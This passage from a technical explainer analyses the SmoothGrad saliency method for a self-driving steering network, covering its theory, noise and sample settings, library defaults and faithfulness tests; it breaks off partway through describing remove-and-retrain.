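SmoothGrad's average can also be interpreted without derivatives. LIME, a popular explanation method, makes altered copies of an input, records the network's output for each and fits a simple model to the results. In *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) studied a simplified version called C-LIME, which adds Gaussian noise to the input and fits a plain linear model by least squares. Unlike LIME, it doesn't sort values into bins, give nearby copies extra weight or penalize complicated models.

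They proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad give the same expected result when they use the same noise. For pixel i, both equal

cov(f(x + ε), εᵢ) / σ²

The proof uses Stein's lemma, an identity that turns the average derivative of a function of normal variables into a covariance. An engineer could, in principle, run a steering network on very many noisy copies of an image and plot the steering angle against the noise in one pixel. The slope of the best-fitting line would be that pixel's SmoothGrad value.

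Even the best-fitting line can fit the output poorly. In the worked example at σ = 0.1, the line accounts for two thirds of the variance in the output and the ripple accounts for the rest. The line is also fitted to noise that changes each pixel independently, whereas a passing shadow darkens hundreds of neighbouring pixels at once. If the network responds to the combination of pixels, the sum of their separate effects may not match its response.

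The two methods need very different amounts of computing for images. A linear model of DAVE-2's input has 39,601 unknowns, counting the constant, so least squares needs at least that many noisy copies to determine them all. SmoothGrad gets a slope for every input value from each copy. In Agarwal and colleagues' bounds, the number of copies that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs for SmoothGrad, but slightly faster than in proportion to that number for C-LIME. Their experiments used small networks, with two layers of 10 units and between 2 and 15 inputs, on data such as company accounts and online shopping records. In those experiments, the two methods nearly agreed after about 100 copies.

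They also proved a result about robustness, meaning how little the explanation changes when the input changes slightly. With unlimited copies, the difference between the maps of two images is at most proportional to

(G/σ) · ‖x − x′‖

where G is the largest gradient the network has anywhere and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the images. Doubling the noise level halves this limit, and the number of pixels does not enter it. For networks whose output has a maximum size F, Wang and colleagues derived a limit proportional to F/σ², which falls faster as the noise rises. Neither result bears on faithfulness, because a map that was identical for every image would satisfy both perfectly.

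### An apparent contradiction

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, had concluded that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. They expanded the average as a Taylor series, which expresses a function's values near a point through its derivatives at that point. For a single pixel the series is

E[f′(x + ε)] = f′(x) + (σ²/2)·f⁽³⁾(x) + (σ⁴/8)·f⁽⁵⁾(x) + …

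where f⁽³⁾ and f⁽⁵⁾ are the third and fifth derivatives. The first term is the raw gradient and the others contain higher derivatives. Since no term corresponded to smoothing, they inferred that there was none, and suggested that higher derivatives might explain why the maps look better.

The series and the blurring result describe the same quantity, and the smoothing is in the sum of the terms. In the worked example, the series multiplies the ripple's slope by

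1 − 800σ² + (800σ²)²/2 − (800σ²)³/6 + …

which is the standard series for exp(−800σ²). At σ = 0.05 the terms are 1 − 2 + 2 − 1.33 + 0.67 and so on. None of them looks like smoothing, but they add up to 0.135, the same reduction as before.

The expansion also requires a function with many derivatives. On each linear piece of a ReLU network all the higher derivatives are zero, so the series gives just the raw gradient, which is the wrong average near where two pieces meet. For a single ReLU with an input of 0.1 and noise of standard deviation 0.2, the raw slope is 1 but the true average is 0.69, because 31% of the noisy copies switch the unit off. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that most networks are only piecewise smooth, and argue that a network can closely approximate a smooth function. But two functions with nearly equal values can have very different derivatives. They are right, though,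 that SmoothGrad depends on more than the gradient at the image.

### Other ways to average

In 2024 some researchers still regarded the reason for SmoothGrad's effect as unknown. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, set out to derive it from general mathematics. They treat SmoothGrad as mollification, which means smoothing a rough function by taking a weighted average around each point. A function called the kernel, φ, sets the weights. Because nobody can compute such an average exactly for an image with thousands of pixels, they estimate it from N random shifts tᵢ:

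(1/N) Σᵢ ∇f(x − tᵢ) · φ(tᵢ)/p(tᵢ)

Here p is the probability density of the shifts. If φ and p are the same Gaussian, the ratio is 1 and the formula becomes SmoothGrad. The kernel φ determines what the estimate converges to, and p affects only how quickly it converges.

Zhou and colleagues constructed four other kernels to replace the Gaussian. Each blurs the network differently, so each can give a different map of the same image. The Gaussian is a convenient choice, but there is no mathematical reason to treat its map as the correct one.

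### Noise as a filter

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, analyse the average by splitting the network's response into components of different frequencies. Frequency here means how rapidly the output rises and falls as a pixel gets brighter. They found that this often goes together with fine patterns in the picture, but the two are different.

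For one pixel, a ripple of height A and frequency k adds at most this much to the averaged gradient:

A · k · exp(−k²σ²/2)

The factor k comes from taking the derivative, which amplifies rapid ripples, and the exponential comes from averaging over the noise, which suppresses them. Together they form a band-pass filter. For ripples of equal height, the result is small when k is very low or very high and largest when k = 1/σ, which is 20 at σ = 0.05 and 10 at σ = 0.1.

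Changing the noise level can therefore reverse the ranking of two pixels. Suppose each produces a ripple of height 0.05 in the output, with a frequency of 10 for pixel A and 40 for pixel B. At the steepest points, the raw gradients are 0.5 and 2, so B seems four times as important. Smoothing with σ = 0.05 reduces them to 0.44 and 0.27, which puts A ahead, and the order changes at about σ = 0.043. Each ranking is correct for the network as blurred at that noise level, so someone who tries several levels and keeps the map that looks best is also choosing which of the network's responses to display.

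### Whether the speckle is real

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, argued that researchers had built several methods on untested explanations of the speckle. To test whether the maps are truthful, they covered the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with a 10 × 10 patch of random values and trained a convolutional network on the altered images. The patch carried no information about the category, and the network's accuracy hardly changed. But the raw-gradient maps were not blank in that corner, which the researchers took as proof that the maps can be untruthful.

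The experiment supports a different conclusion, because a network can respond to the patch even though it is useless for the task. By definition, a non-zero gradient means that changing the patch changes the score. Kim and colleagues themselves hypothesize that networks fail to filter out irrelevant features on the way to the output. If so, the map accurately shows sensitivity to something the network should ignore, which is what an engineer looking for a bad dependence would want to see.

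Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue more directly that the speckle reflects the network. They trained convolutional networks that differed only in how much they rounded the crease of the ReLU. On all four image sets, sharper creases gave grainier raw-gradient maps. The average spatial frequency of the map, their measure of graininess in scaled units, was 0.390 for an ordinary ReLU network and 0.202 for one with strongly rounded units. They computed the raw gradient the same way each time, so the difference must come from the functions the networks learned.

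They call the change in graininess that a method introduces its "explanation gap". SmoothGrad lowered the graininess of the ReLU network's maps from 0.390 to 0.286, but that of the rounded network's maps only from 0.202 to 0.196. For the image classifier ResNet50, it fell from 0.263 to 0.247. So SmoothGrad removes a good deal from the map when the network has sharp responses, but very little otherwise.

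By this measure, a map is less faithful the further it departs from the raw gradient, so the raw gradient always has a gap of zero. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know the effect of tiny changes in brightness. For larger changes, the raw gradient may be a poor guide, as it was when the pixel in the worked example brightened by a full ripple.

Both sides of the dispute with Smilkov and colleagues agree that the derivative really fluctuates, but they disagree about whether the fluctuations matter. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still calls it uncertain whether the noise encodes real features of the model. For a steering network, whether the fluctuations matter depends on the failure being studied. Sensitivity to faint changes in single pixels would show up in the fluctuations, while the effect of a large change in brightness may depend mostly on the trend.

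### Variants

Several methods use the same noisy copies but combine them differently. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that if absolute values are taken before averaging, the result is no longer the gradient of any smoothed model. Taking absolute values after averaging, to draw the map, leaves the average itself intact.

SmoothGrad-Squared squares each gradient before averaging. VarGrad computes the variance of the gradients across the copies. With enough copies the three quantities obey a simple relation for each pixel:

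SmoothGrad-Squared = (SmoothGrad)² + VarGrad

The table shows them applied to the network from the previous section that steers by two lane markings, y = 0.5L − 0.5R, and to the one-pixel example with the ripple.

| Method | Two markings (L, R) | Ripple example, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | +0.5, −0.5 | 0.50 |
| Average of absolute gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.31 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.25, 0.25 | 2.25 |
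| VarGrad | 0, 0 | 2.00 |

VarGrad gives both lane markings a score of zero, even though they determine the steering completely, because their gradients are the same in every copy. Seo and colleagues describe VarGrad as independent of the gradient, but more exactly, it is unchanged by adding a steady trend to the network's response. VarGrad shows where the gradient is unstable, so it can complement a SmoothGrad map but cannot replace it. Dividing VarGrad by n gives the squared standard error of the SmoothGrad value, which measures how much random error remains in the map.

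Mehrpanah and colleagues prefer squared gradients in their spectral analysis, partly because positive and negative values cannot cancel. For a steering network, however, squaring removes the distinction between left and right. They also argue that more noise filters rapid ripples out of the squared average, as it does for the plain average. The ripple example contradicts this, because the averaged square settles at 2.25 as the noise grows, with 2 coming from the ripple and only 0.25 from the trend. A high SmoothGrad-Squared score may therefore come from a response that rises and falls many times without any overall direction.

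NoiseGrad, a method by Bykov and colleagues, perturbs the network's weights instead of the image. As Zhou and colleagues define it, each repetition multiplies the weights by random numbers with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, computes the gradient at the clean image and adds it to the average. This avoids speckled input, but the map describes the average behaviour of many altered networks rather than the behaviour of the network in the car. FusionGrad perturbs both the image and the weights.

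A developer can also add noise to the images during training. Smilkov and colleagues tried this on a network for handwritten digits and on Inception, a large image classifier. Training with noise made the maps cleaner, and combining it with SmoothGrad made them cleaner still. Unlike the other variants, noisy training produces a new set of weights. The retrained steering network may not rely on a faint shadow that the original relied on, so a clean map of it would be no evidence about the original.

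## Choosing the noise level and the number of copies

Computing a SmoothGrad map requires a noise level σ and a sample count n, which is the number of noisy copies of the input. The noise level determines which blurred version of the network the map describes. Agarwal and colleagues use separate symbols for the expected map, which an unlimited number of copies would give, and the average over the copies actually drawn. Drawing more copies brings the average closer to the expected map, but it can't correct a badly chosen noise level.

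Sarpong and Commey describe a trade-off in which less noise keeps the map closer to the network's behaviour at the actual image, while more noise makes the map more stable from one image to the next.

### Where the usual settings come from

The usual advice to use 10% to 20% noise and up to 50 copies comes from Smilkov and colleagues, who tested Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet. They judged both numbers by eye because they considered measuring the quality of a map an unsolved problem. To choose the noise level, they compared maps of five photographs of gazelles, averaging 50 copies for each map. Noise of 10% to 20% seemed to balance the sharpness of the map against the structure of the original image, though they said the ideal level depends on the input. They then fixed the noise at 10%, varied the number of copies and saw little change in the maps beyond 50.

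This evidence is about how plausible the maps look, and none of it concerns steering. A steering network may depend on thin lines in an image 66 pixels high. Noise could hide those lines even at a level that leaves a large object with a distinctive outline, such as a gazelle, recognisable in a photograph.

Programmers have since built similar settings into software, including the *Saliency Library* (2017) from PAIR, a Google research group, the medical imaging toolkit MONAI, and tf-keras-vis, which works with Keras networks. Xplique's *SquareGrad* documents that library's version of SmoothGrad-Squared. Researchers in other fields use comparable numbers, as in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of networks that learn by trial and error.

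| Source | Noise level | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Smilkov and colleagues | 10–20% | 50 |
| PAIR | 15% | 25 |
| MONAI | 15% | 25 |
| tf-keras-vis | 20% | 0 |
| Xplique | about 20% advised, σ = 0.15 in the example | 50 in the example |
| *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | σ = 0.1 | 20 |

tf-keras-vis sets the number of copies to zero by default, so a user who doesn't change it gets the raw gradient. The settings in the other rows are similar, but that is weak support for using the same values on a steering network, because these settings largely follow the original paper.

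### What 20% means in pixel values

Smilkov and colleagues define the noise level as σ divided by the range of the pixel values, x_max − x_min. The same percentage therefore gives a different σ if the pixels are scaled to a different range.

| Pixel scale | σ at 10% | σ at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0 to 255 | 25.5 | 51 |

DAVE-2's first layer rescales the pixels, so a program may feed the network raw values from 0 to 255. If σ is set to 0.2 as though the values ran from 0 to 1, the noise is less than 0.1% of the range. This mistake is easy to miss because the result will usually look just like the raw gradient. The scale also changes the map's units, so a gradient of 2 degrees per unit of brightness on the 0-to-1 scale becomes about 0.008 degrees per grey level on the 0-to-255 scale. The pattern of the map stays the same if σ is rescaled to match.

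Colour complicates matters further. NVIDIA's engineers convert each image to YUV before passing it to DAVE-2. The Y plane holds brightness, while U and V hold the differences between blue or red and that brightness:

Y = 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B

U = 0.492(B − Y)

V = 0.877(R − Y)

Software that stores all three YUV planes on a scale of 0 to 255 usually adds 128 to U and V, so neutral grey is 128 in both. Asphalt, white paint, concrete and cloud are nearly grey, so much of a road image has U and V values close to 128. If these values differ from 128 by only about 10 in a frame, noise with σ = 51 is about five times as large as the natural variation.

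In RGB terms, 20% noise in every YUV plane is equivalent to about 30% noise in red, 24% in green and 45% in blue. Adding 20% noise to red, green and blue before the conversion to YUV has a much milder effect, and the Y plane receives only 13% noise because the independent errors partly cancel in the weighted sum. "20% noise" on DAVE-2 can therefore mean two quite different experiments. Setting σ separately for each plane, in proportion to how much that plane varies in the training images, avoids overwhelming the colour planes with noise.

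The range is also ambiguous, since it could mean the range of the pixel scale or the range of values in the image. tf-keras-vis and MONAI use the image's own maximum and minimum. In fog, where brightness might run only from 0.4 to 0.7, a 20% setting gives σ = 0.06. On a dark road with values from 0 to 0.3, σ is also 0.06, but it jumps to 0.2 if an oncoming headlight raises a single pixel to 1. The map may then change all over the frame, partly because the noise has more than tripled. For video, it is better to fix σ in pixel units.

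### Noise that leaves the valid range

A camera cannot record a brightness below 0 or above the maximum, but Gaussian noise has no such limits. For a pixel of brightness x on the 0-to-1 scale, the probability that its noisy value falls outside the range is

P(out) = Φ(−x/σ) + Φ(−(1 − x)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The two terms are the chances of falling below 0 and of rising above 1. At σ = 0.2, a pixel of brightness 0.1 is half a standard deviation above zero, so it falls below zero 31% of the time. A mid-grey pixel leaves the range only about 1% of the time.

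| Brightness | σ = 0.05 | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (deep shadow) | 34% | 42% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 16% | 31% |
| 0.3 | under 0.01% | 0.1% | 6.7% |
| 0.5 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 1.2% |

The figures for bright pixels mirror these, so white paint at 0.9 behaves like a dark pixel at 0.1. Night scenes are affected most, and even reducing σ fourfold makes little difference for very dark pixels.

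If all brightness levels are equally common in an image, the formula gives an average of 16% impossible values at σ = 0.2. Each noisy copy of DAVE-2's input would then contain about 6,300 such values out of 39,600.

*Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation* (2024) points out that researchers set σ by hand or by rule of thumb. In *AdaptGrad* (2025), a later version of the work, Zhou, Ma and colleagues argue that this practice adds noise to the smoothed gradients and link that noise to out-of-range values.

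AdaptGrad adapts the noise to limit out-of-range pixel values. One way to do this is to give each pixel its own σ, chosen so that the noisy value stays in range with a set probability, such as 0.95. By that criterion alone, a pixel of brightness 0.1 can have a σ of about 0.06 and a mid-grey pixel about 0.26. A pixel at exactly 0 or 1 cannot have any noise, because any noise would push it out of range half the time.

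On a road image, this rule would add little noise to deep shadows and bright paint but a lot to grey asphalt. It would also make the noise depend on the scene. When a cloud darkens the road, each pixel's σ changes, so the maps from before and after are for differently blurred networks. An engineer comparing the two maps could not attribute the whole difference to the change in light.

Zhou and colleagues report that AdaptGrad removes almost all the noise in raw gradients and gives clearer maps than the alternatives they tested. However, a method could produce clear maps by hiding small but real influences, so clarity doesn't establish that a map is faithful to the network.

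A simpler remedy is to clip the noisy copies, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. tf-keras-vis and MONAI don't do this. Clipping keeps every pixel valid but gives the copies less contrast than the original. At σ = 0.2, black pixels average 0.08 after clipping and white pixels average 0.92. With clipping, the usual average of gradients at the noisy copies is also no longer the exact gradient of a blurred network.

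### Noisy copies as road images

Even if every value stays in range, a noisy copy can be out-of-distribution. The straight-line distance between the original and a noisy copy of DAVE-2's input, treating each image as a list of 39,600 numbers, is about

σ√39,600 ≈ 0.2 × 199 ≈ 40

Brightening the whole image by 0.2 moves it as far from the original as the noise does. But training footage contains roads in many kinds of light and is unlikely to contain strong independent noise in every pixel. The network's response to the brighter image therefore has some basis in its training, while its response to the noisy copy may have very little.

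The noise starts to cause problems in the first convolutional layer, where each kernel computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the pixel noise is independent with standard deviation σ, the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ times the square root of the sum of the squared weights. A kernel that averages its 75 inputs therefore reduces noise of 0.2 to 0.02. A kernel that subtracts one pixel from its neighbour raises it to 0.28, which could exceed the contrast between a worn lane marking and the asphalt.

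ReLU then turns the noise into a systematic error. On plain asphalt, the subtracting kernel's output should be zero. With noise, its sum is positive in about half the copies, and ReLU sets the negative sums in the rest to zero. The average output becomes 0.4 × 0.28 ≈ 0.11, as if there were a faint edge at every point on the road. Averaging over more copies doesn't remove this error, because it is never negative and so can't cancel out.

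Distant lane markings may be only a pixel or two wide at DAVE-2's resolution, so the network's kernels have few pixels over which to average out the noise. Strong noise is therefore likely to hide the far end of the road before it hides the kerb beside the car. Someone reading a SmoothGrad map made with a high σ could then wrongly conclude that the network ignores the distant road.

### Checking the noise against the steering angle

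The network predicts a steering angle for each noisy copy when the gradient is computed, so recording these angles adds almost no work and provides a check on the noise level. If the angles are far from the one predicted for the clean image, the noise has changed the behaviour that the map should explain, and σ should be lower.

Suppose a network steers 6 degrees left on a clean image of a bend, and its steering angle typically differs from a human driver's by 1 degree. The invented numbers below are for 50 noisy copies at each noise level.

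| Noise level | Average angle | Standard deviation of the angles | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.8° left | 0.5° | 0.2° |
| 10% | 5.1° left | 1.2° | 0.9° |
| 20% | 1.9° left | 2.4° | 4.1° |

At 20% noise, the average command is nearly straight ahead, so a car following it would leave the bend. Chance can't explain this, because the standard error of the average is only 2.4/√50 ≈ 0.34 degrees. A map made at this level would show what influences the network when it has mostly stopped steering into the bend. At 10%, the average command drifts by just under the network's usual error, though the commands for many individual copies are further off. At 5%, the network still steers much as it does on the clean image.

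The standard deviation of the steering angles matters as well as the average. If the network steers 10 degrees left on half the copies and 2 degrees left on the other half, the average is still 6, but hardly any copy reproduces the original decision.

The check also has to include bends. A network that can no longer detect the road may output a command close to the average in its training data, which is usually near straight ahead. On a straight road, that would look like perfect agreement.

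A practical procedure for choosing σ is:

1. Collect a few dozen frames, including left and right bends, strong shadows and poor light.
2. Set a tolerance for the drift and for the standard deviation, such as the network's typical error against human drivers.
3. Record the angles at several noise levels, for example 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, and reject any level that exceeds the tolerance on more than a few frames.
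4. Compute maps at two or more of the remaining levels, and treat a highlight that appears at only one of them with caution.

Setting the tolerance for steering changes before looking at the maps stops the engineer from picking the noise level that gives the most appealing picture. Sometimes the only noise levels within the tolerance will be so low that the average looks like the raw gradient. A higher level would then give a cleaner map, but the noise would have changed the network's steering by more than the tolerance allows.

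A network can pass the check and still use different cues on the noisy copies. For example, it might steer by the lane markings on the clean image and by the large, dark shape of the verge on the noisy ones, and turn by 6 degrees in both cases.

The recorded angles can also show how much of the network's response the map captures. As the previous section explained, SmoothGrad gives the slopes of the best-fitting line through the outputs for the noisy copies. The share of the variance in the angles that this line accounts for is

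σ² Σᵢ SGᵢ² / Var(angle)

In the invented example at 10% noise, if the squared SmoothGrad values add up to 100, the share is 0.01 × 100/1.44, or 69%. A share of 10% would mean that most of the network's response depends on combinations of pixels or is not proportional to the pixel changes, and a map with one slope per pixel leaves this out. Random errors in the map inflate the sum of squares. An engineer can avoid this by making one map from each half of the copies, multiplying the two maps pixel by pixel and adding up the products.

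### Sampling error and the number of copies

Let s be the standard deviation of one pixel's gradient from copy to copy. Because the copies are independent, the sum of n gradients has variance ns². Dividing the sum by n divides its variance by n², leaving s²/n, so the standard error of the pixel's SmoothGrad value is

s/√n

| Copies | Standard error | Gradient passes per second at 10 frames per second |
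|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00s | 10 |
| 20 | 0.22s | 200 |
| 50 | 0.14s | 500 |
| 100 | 0.10s | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.05s | 4,000 |

The amount of computation grows in proportion to n, but halving the error takes four times as many copies. Going from 50 to 100 copies doubles the computation and reduces the error only from 0.14s to 0.10s, which helps explain why Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50.

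A map that has stopped changing visibly may still be too imprecise for ranking pixels. Suppose s is 3 degrees per unit of brightness everywhere. With 50 copies the standard error is 0.42, so a pixel on a lane marking with a true value of 2 stands out clearly, but a pixel in a faint shadow with a true value of 0.3 does not. Reducing the standard error to 0.15, half the shadow pixel's value, would take 400 copies. An engineer looking for weak dependencies therefore needs many more copies than one who only wants to see the strongest ones.

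False highlights are likely because the image has so many pixels. DAVE-2's input has 13,200, and the largest of that many independent errors is typically about four standard errors from zero. With 50 copies, a pixel with no real influence could therefore reach about 0.57s by chance. Neighbouring pixels' errors are probably related, so the exact figure will differ, but an isolated bright dot is weak evidence that the pixel influences the steering.

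Users can calculate s, the square root of VarGrad, for every pixel from running sums of the gradients and their squares. They could start with 20 copies, find the standard error of the pixels of interest, and then add as many copies as they need for their question.

Pairing each noise pattern ε with its negative, −ε, can reduce the error without extra computation. If a single ReLU's input is exactly zero before noise is added, one copy in each pair switches it on and the other switches it off, so one pair gives the exact average. Pairing helps less where opposite noise doesn't change the gradient in opposite ways.

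In video, fresh noise for each frame makes the map flicker even when the scene hardly changes. The difference between two successive maps then has a standard error of s√(2/n), or 0.32s at 20 copies. Using the same noise patterns in both frames gives the two maps similar errors, which partly cancel in the difference:

standard error of the difference = s√(2(1 − ρ)/n)

Here ρ is the correlation between the two frames' gradients when both receive the same noise. If ρ is 0.9, the error falls to 0.10s, which would take 200 copies to match with fresh noise. tf-keras-vis uses the numerical library NumPy to draw new noise on every call, but a user can repeat the same noise by resetting NumPy's random seed to the same number before each call.

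Shared noise makes changes between frames easier to see, but it does not make any single map more accurate. A false highlight may stay in the same place for many frames, and a viewer could take this as proof that it is real. Recomputing the maps for a few frames with a different seed would show that the highlight is false.

Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, try to avoid the trade-off between precision and computing time. They point out that people use few copies because more would take too long. A gradient calculation multiplies the derivatives of the network's successive layers, and SmoothGrad repeats the whole calculation for each copy. The paper's method, SmoothDiff, breaks the expected derivative into parts and concentrates on the nonlinear steps, because the derivative of a weighted sum is the same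 in every copy. They report a speed-up of more than 100 times.

Averaging the layers separately can give a different result from averaging the finished gradients. Suppose two ReLUs in a chain are on in the same half of the copies. The average of the product of their derivatives is 0.5, but the product of the average derivatives is 0.25. The two are equal only when the ReLUs switch independently. For a steering network, it would be sensible to compare SmoothDiff with SmoothGrad on a few frames, using several hundred copies of each, before relying on the faster method.

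### Absolute values before or after averaging

Speckle disappears from a SmoothGrad map because positive and negative fluctuations cancel. If a program takes absolute values before it averages, nothing can cancel.

Consider a pixel that has no overall influence on the steering, with gradients that vary normally around zero with standard deviation s. The average absolute value of such a gradient is

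s√(2/π) ≈ 0.80s

If the program takes the absolute value of each copy's gradient before averaging, the expected average is about 0.80s for any number of copies. If it averages the signed gradients and then takes the absolute value, the expected result for n copies is about 0.80s/√n, which is 0.18s at 20 copies. The table compares this pixel with one on a lane marking, whose gradients vary just as much but around a mean of 0.5s.

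| Pixel | Absolute value per copy, any n | Absolute value after averaging, n = 20 | Absolute value after averaging, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overall influence | 0.80s | 0.18s | 0.08s |
| Lane marking | 0.90s | 0.50s | 0.50s |
| Ratio | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.3 |

Taking the absolute value of each copy's gradient before averaging gives the lane marking a score only about a tenth higher than that of a pixel with no net effect. Adding copies makes the map look smoother with either method, but it separates the two pixels better only when the average keeps the gradients' signs. With absolute values, a pixel with no net effect would even score well above the lane marking, at 1.60s, if its gradients fluctuated twice as widely.

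tf-keras-vis takes absolute values first by default. Its source code computes the gradient for one noisy copy, applies the absolute value, adds the result to a running total and divides by the number of copies at the end. It then keeps the largest of the three colour values at each pixel. The documentation, tf-keras-vis' *Vanilla Saliency and SmoothGrad*, lists the default for this "gradient modifier" as None, which would leave the signs in place, but the code uses the absolute value. A researcher who relied on the written description would misreport the method.

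The library then rescales each map to run from 0 to 1 by subtracting the map's smallest value and dividing by its range (tf-keras-vis, *Source code for tf_keras_vis.utils*). If the fluctuations were equally strong everywhere, the subtraction would remove the constant 0.80s. In practice s varies across the image, so areas where the gradient merely fluctuates more will still look important.

MONAI has a different default. Its code squares each copy's gradient, adds up the squares, takes the square root of the total and divides by n. The result is the root-mean-square gradient divided by √n:

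√(Σₖ gₖ²)/n = RMS/√n

The whole map therefore becomes fainter as the number of copies grows, and going from 25 copies to 100 halves every value. Even a lane marking with a perfectly steady gradient fades by this factor, so the fading is not a sign that noise is cancelling out. Setting the "magnitude" option to false gives the ordinary signed average.

To get a signed steering map from tf-keras-vis, a user has to change three defaults. Setting the gradient modifier to None keeps the signs during averaging. Setting "keepdims" to true keeps the colour planes separate. Otherwise the program takes the largest signed value across them, so gradients of −2, −1 and −0.5 would become −0.5 and most of a strong leftward influence would disappear. Switching off normalisation keeps zero at zero. In a map running from −3 to +1, normalisation would move zero to 0.75, and pixels with no influence would look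 bright.

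## Tests of faithfulness on image classifiers

A SmoothGrad map may misrepresent the network even with a well-chosen noise level and enough copies. Since 2018, researchers have devised tests of faithfulness that do not rely on how a map looks, mostly for networks that classify photographs. SmoothGrad did worse than a random ranking of the pixels in one well-known test, but better than the raw gradient on every set of images in another. These results conflict largely because the two tests measure different things.

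### Scrambling the weights

If a map reflects what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues based two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). The weight test replaces a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output to the input, and compares the map at each stage with the original. The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels. These labels are unrelated to the images, so the network can only memorise them, and its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels.

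The raw gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The same happened with a network that estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and so, like a steering network, predicted a quantity. SmoothGrad's maps changed substantially in the label test, as the raw gradient's did.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) ran a milder version of the weight test in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, randomising only the last layer of a ResNet-50 classifier. They calculated the rank correlation between the maps from before and after, which is 1 if both maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

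| Map | Raw gradient | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| With signs | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Absolute values | 0.57 | 0.62 |

Once the layer that turns features into class scores was random, the signed SmoothGrad map changed almost completely, but the order of the pixels by absolute value stayed fairly similar. In a steering network, absolute values can even hide a complete reversal of the steering, as the earlier two-marking example showed.

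A viewer could easily miss a failure, because even an untrained convolutional network can produce a map that looks sensible. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies one convolution kernel and a ReLU, then sums over all positions. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which of the nearby ReLUs are on. In a uniform area they are all in the same state, so the gradient is constant, but at an edge some of them switch, so the gradient can vary.

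For example, take one row of a road image, with asphalt of brightness 0.3 and a painted stripe of brightness 0.9, and an arbitrary kernel with weights −1, 0.2 and 1. Away from the ends of the row, the gradient is 0.2 everywhere except at four pixels around the right-hand edge of the stripe, where it is 1.2, 1, −1 and −0.8. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.1 still gives about 1.1 at that edge, compared with 0.13 on plain asphalt, so the map highlights one side of the lane marking even though the kernel was never trained to find lane markings.

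A method that fails the weight test is unsuitable for debugging, because its maps look much the same whatever the network has learned. Passing the test is necessary for a method to be faithful, but not sufficient. For example, a program could use the network's weights to seed a random-number generator and draw the resulting noise as a map. It would pass because the map would change completely whenever the weights changed, but its maps would explain nothing.

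*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) proved that noisy maps have an advantage in this test. A common measure of similarity between maps, SSIM, depends on their covariance, which is zero for unrelated noise patterns. Noisier methods therefore tend to score better. Raw gradients of ReLU networks behave much like noise, and SmoothGrad maps less so. If a SmoothGrad map changes less than a raw-gradient map when the weights change, the reason may simply be that it contains less noise.

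Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when only the upper layers are randomised, because the lower ones still work as before. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of calm water, the layers above cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map stays blank there. In their experiment with VGG-16, the surface of a lake and an area of grass remained unimportant after they randomised the upper layers. In ResNet-34, connections that skip over layers carried information past the random weights, and the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. DAVE-2 has no such connections, but its lower layers might still respond little to plain sky or asphalt, whatever the weights above them.

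The weight test also gives different results from tests that alter the image. When Binder and colleagues blurred parts of photographs and recorded how the class scores changed, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed the raw gradient and integrated gradients.

Other researchers have questioned how far the results generalise. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue from experiments on simple custom tasks that some of the original conclusions may be artefacts of the tasks. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) similarly argues that failures may show that a particular network and task produce explanation-like pictures even with random weights, not that the method always ignores the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that randomising the weights may make the network's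 function less smooth and so add noise to its gradients, which would change the maps for a reason unrelated to what the network had learned. SmoothGrad's results on photographs and digits therefore don't establish how well it would work on a steering network, so an engineer would have to repeat the test there.

### Deleting pixels and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the output degrades. However, an image with most of its pixels missing is unlike the images the network was trained on, so the network may fail for that reason rather than because important information is missing.

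Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured the size of this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. A ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. But new networks trained on images with 90% of the pixels replaced reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore contained most of the information needed, and most of the fall came from testing the first network on a kind of image it had not been trained on.

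Their test, remove-and-retrain (ROAR), uses this second kind of measurement:

1. Train a network and compute a map for every training and test image.
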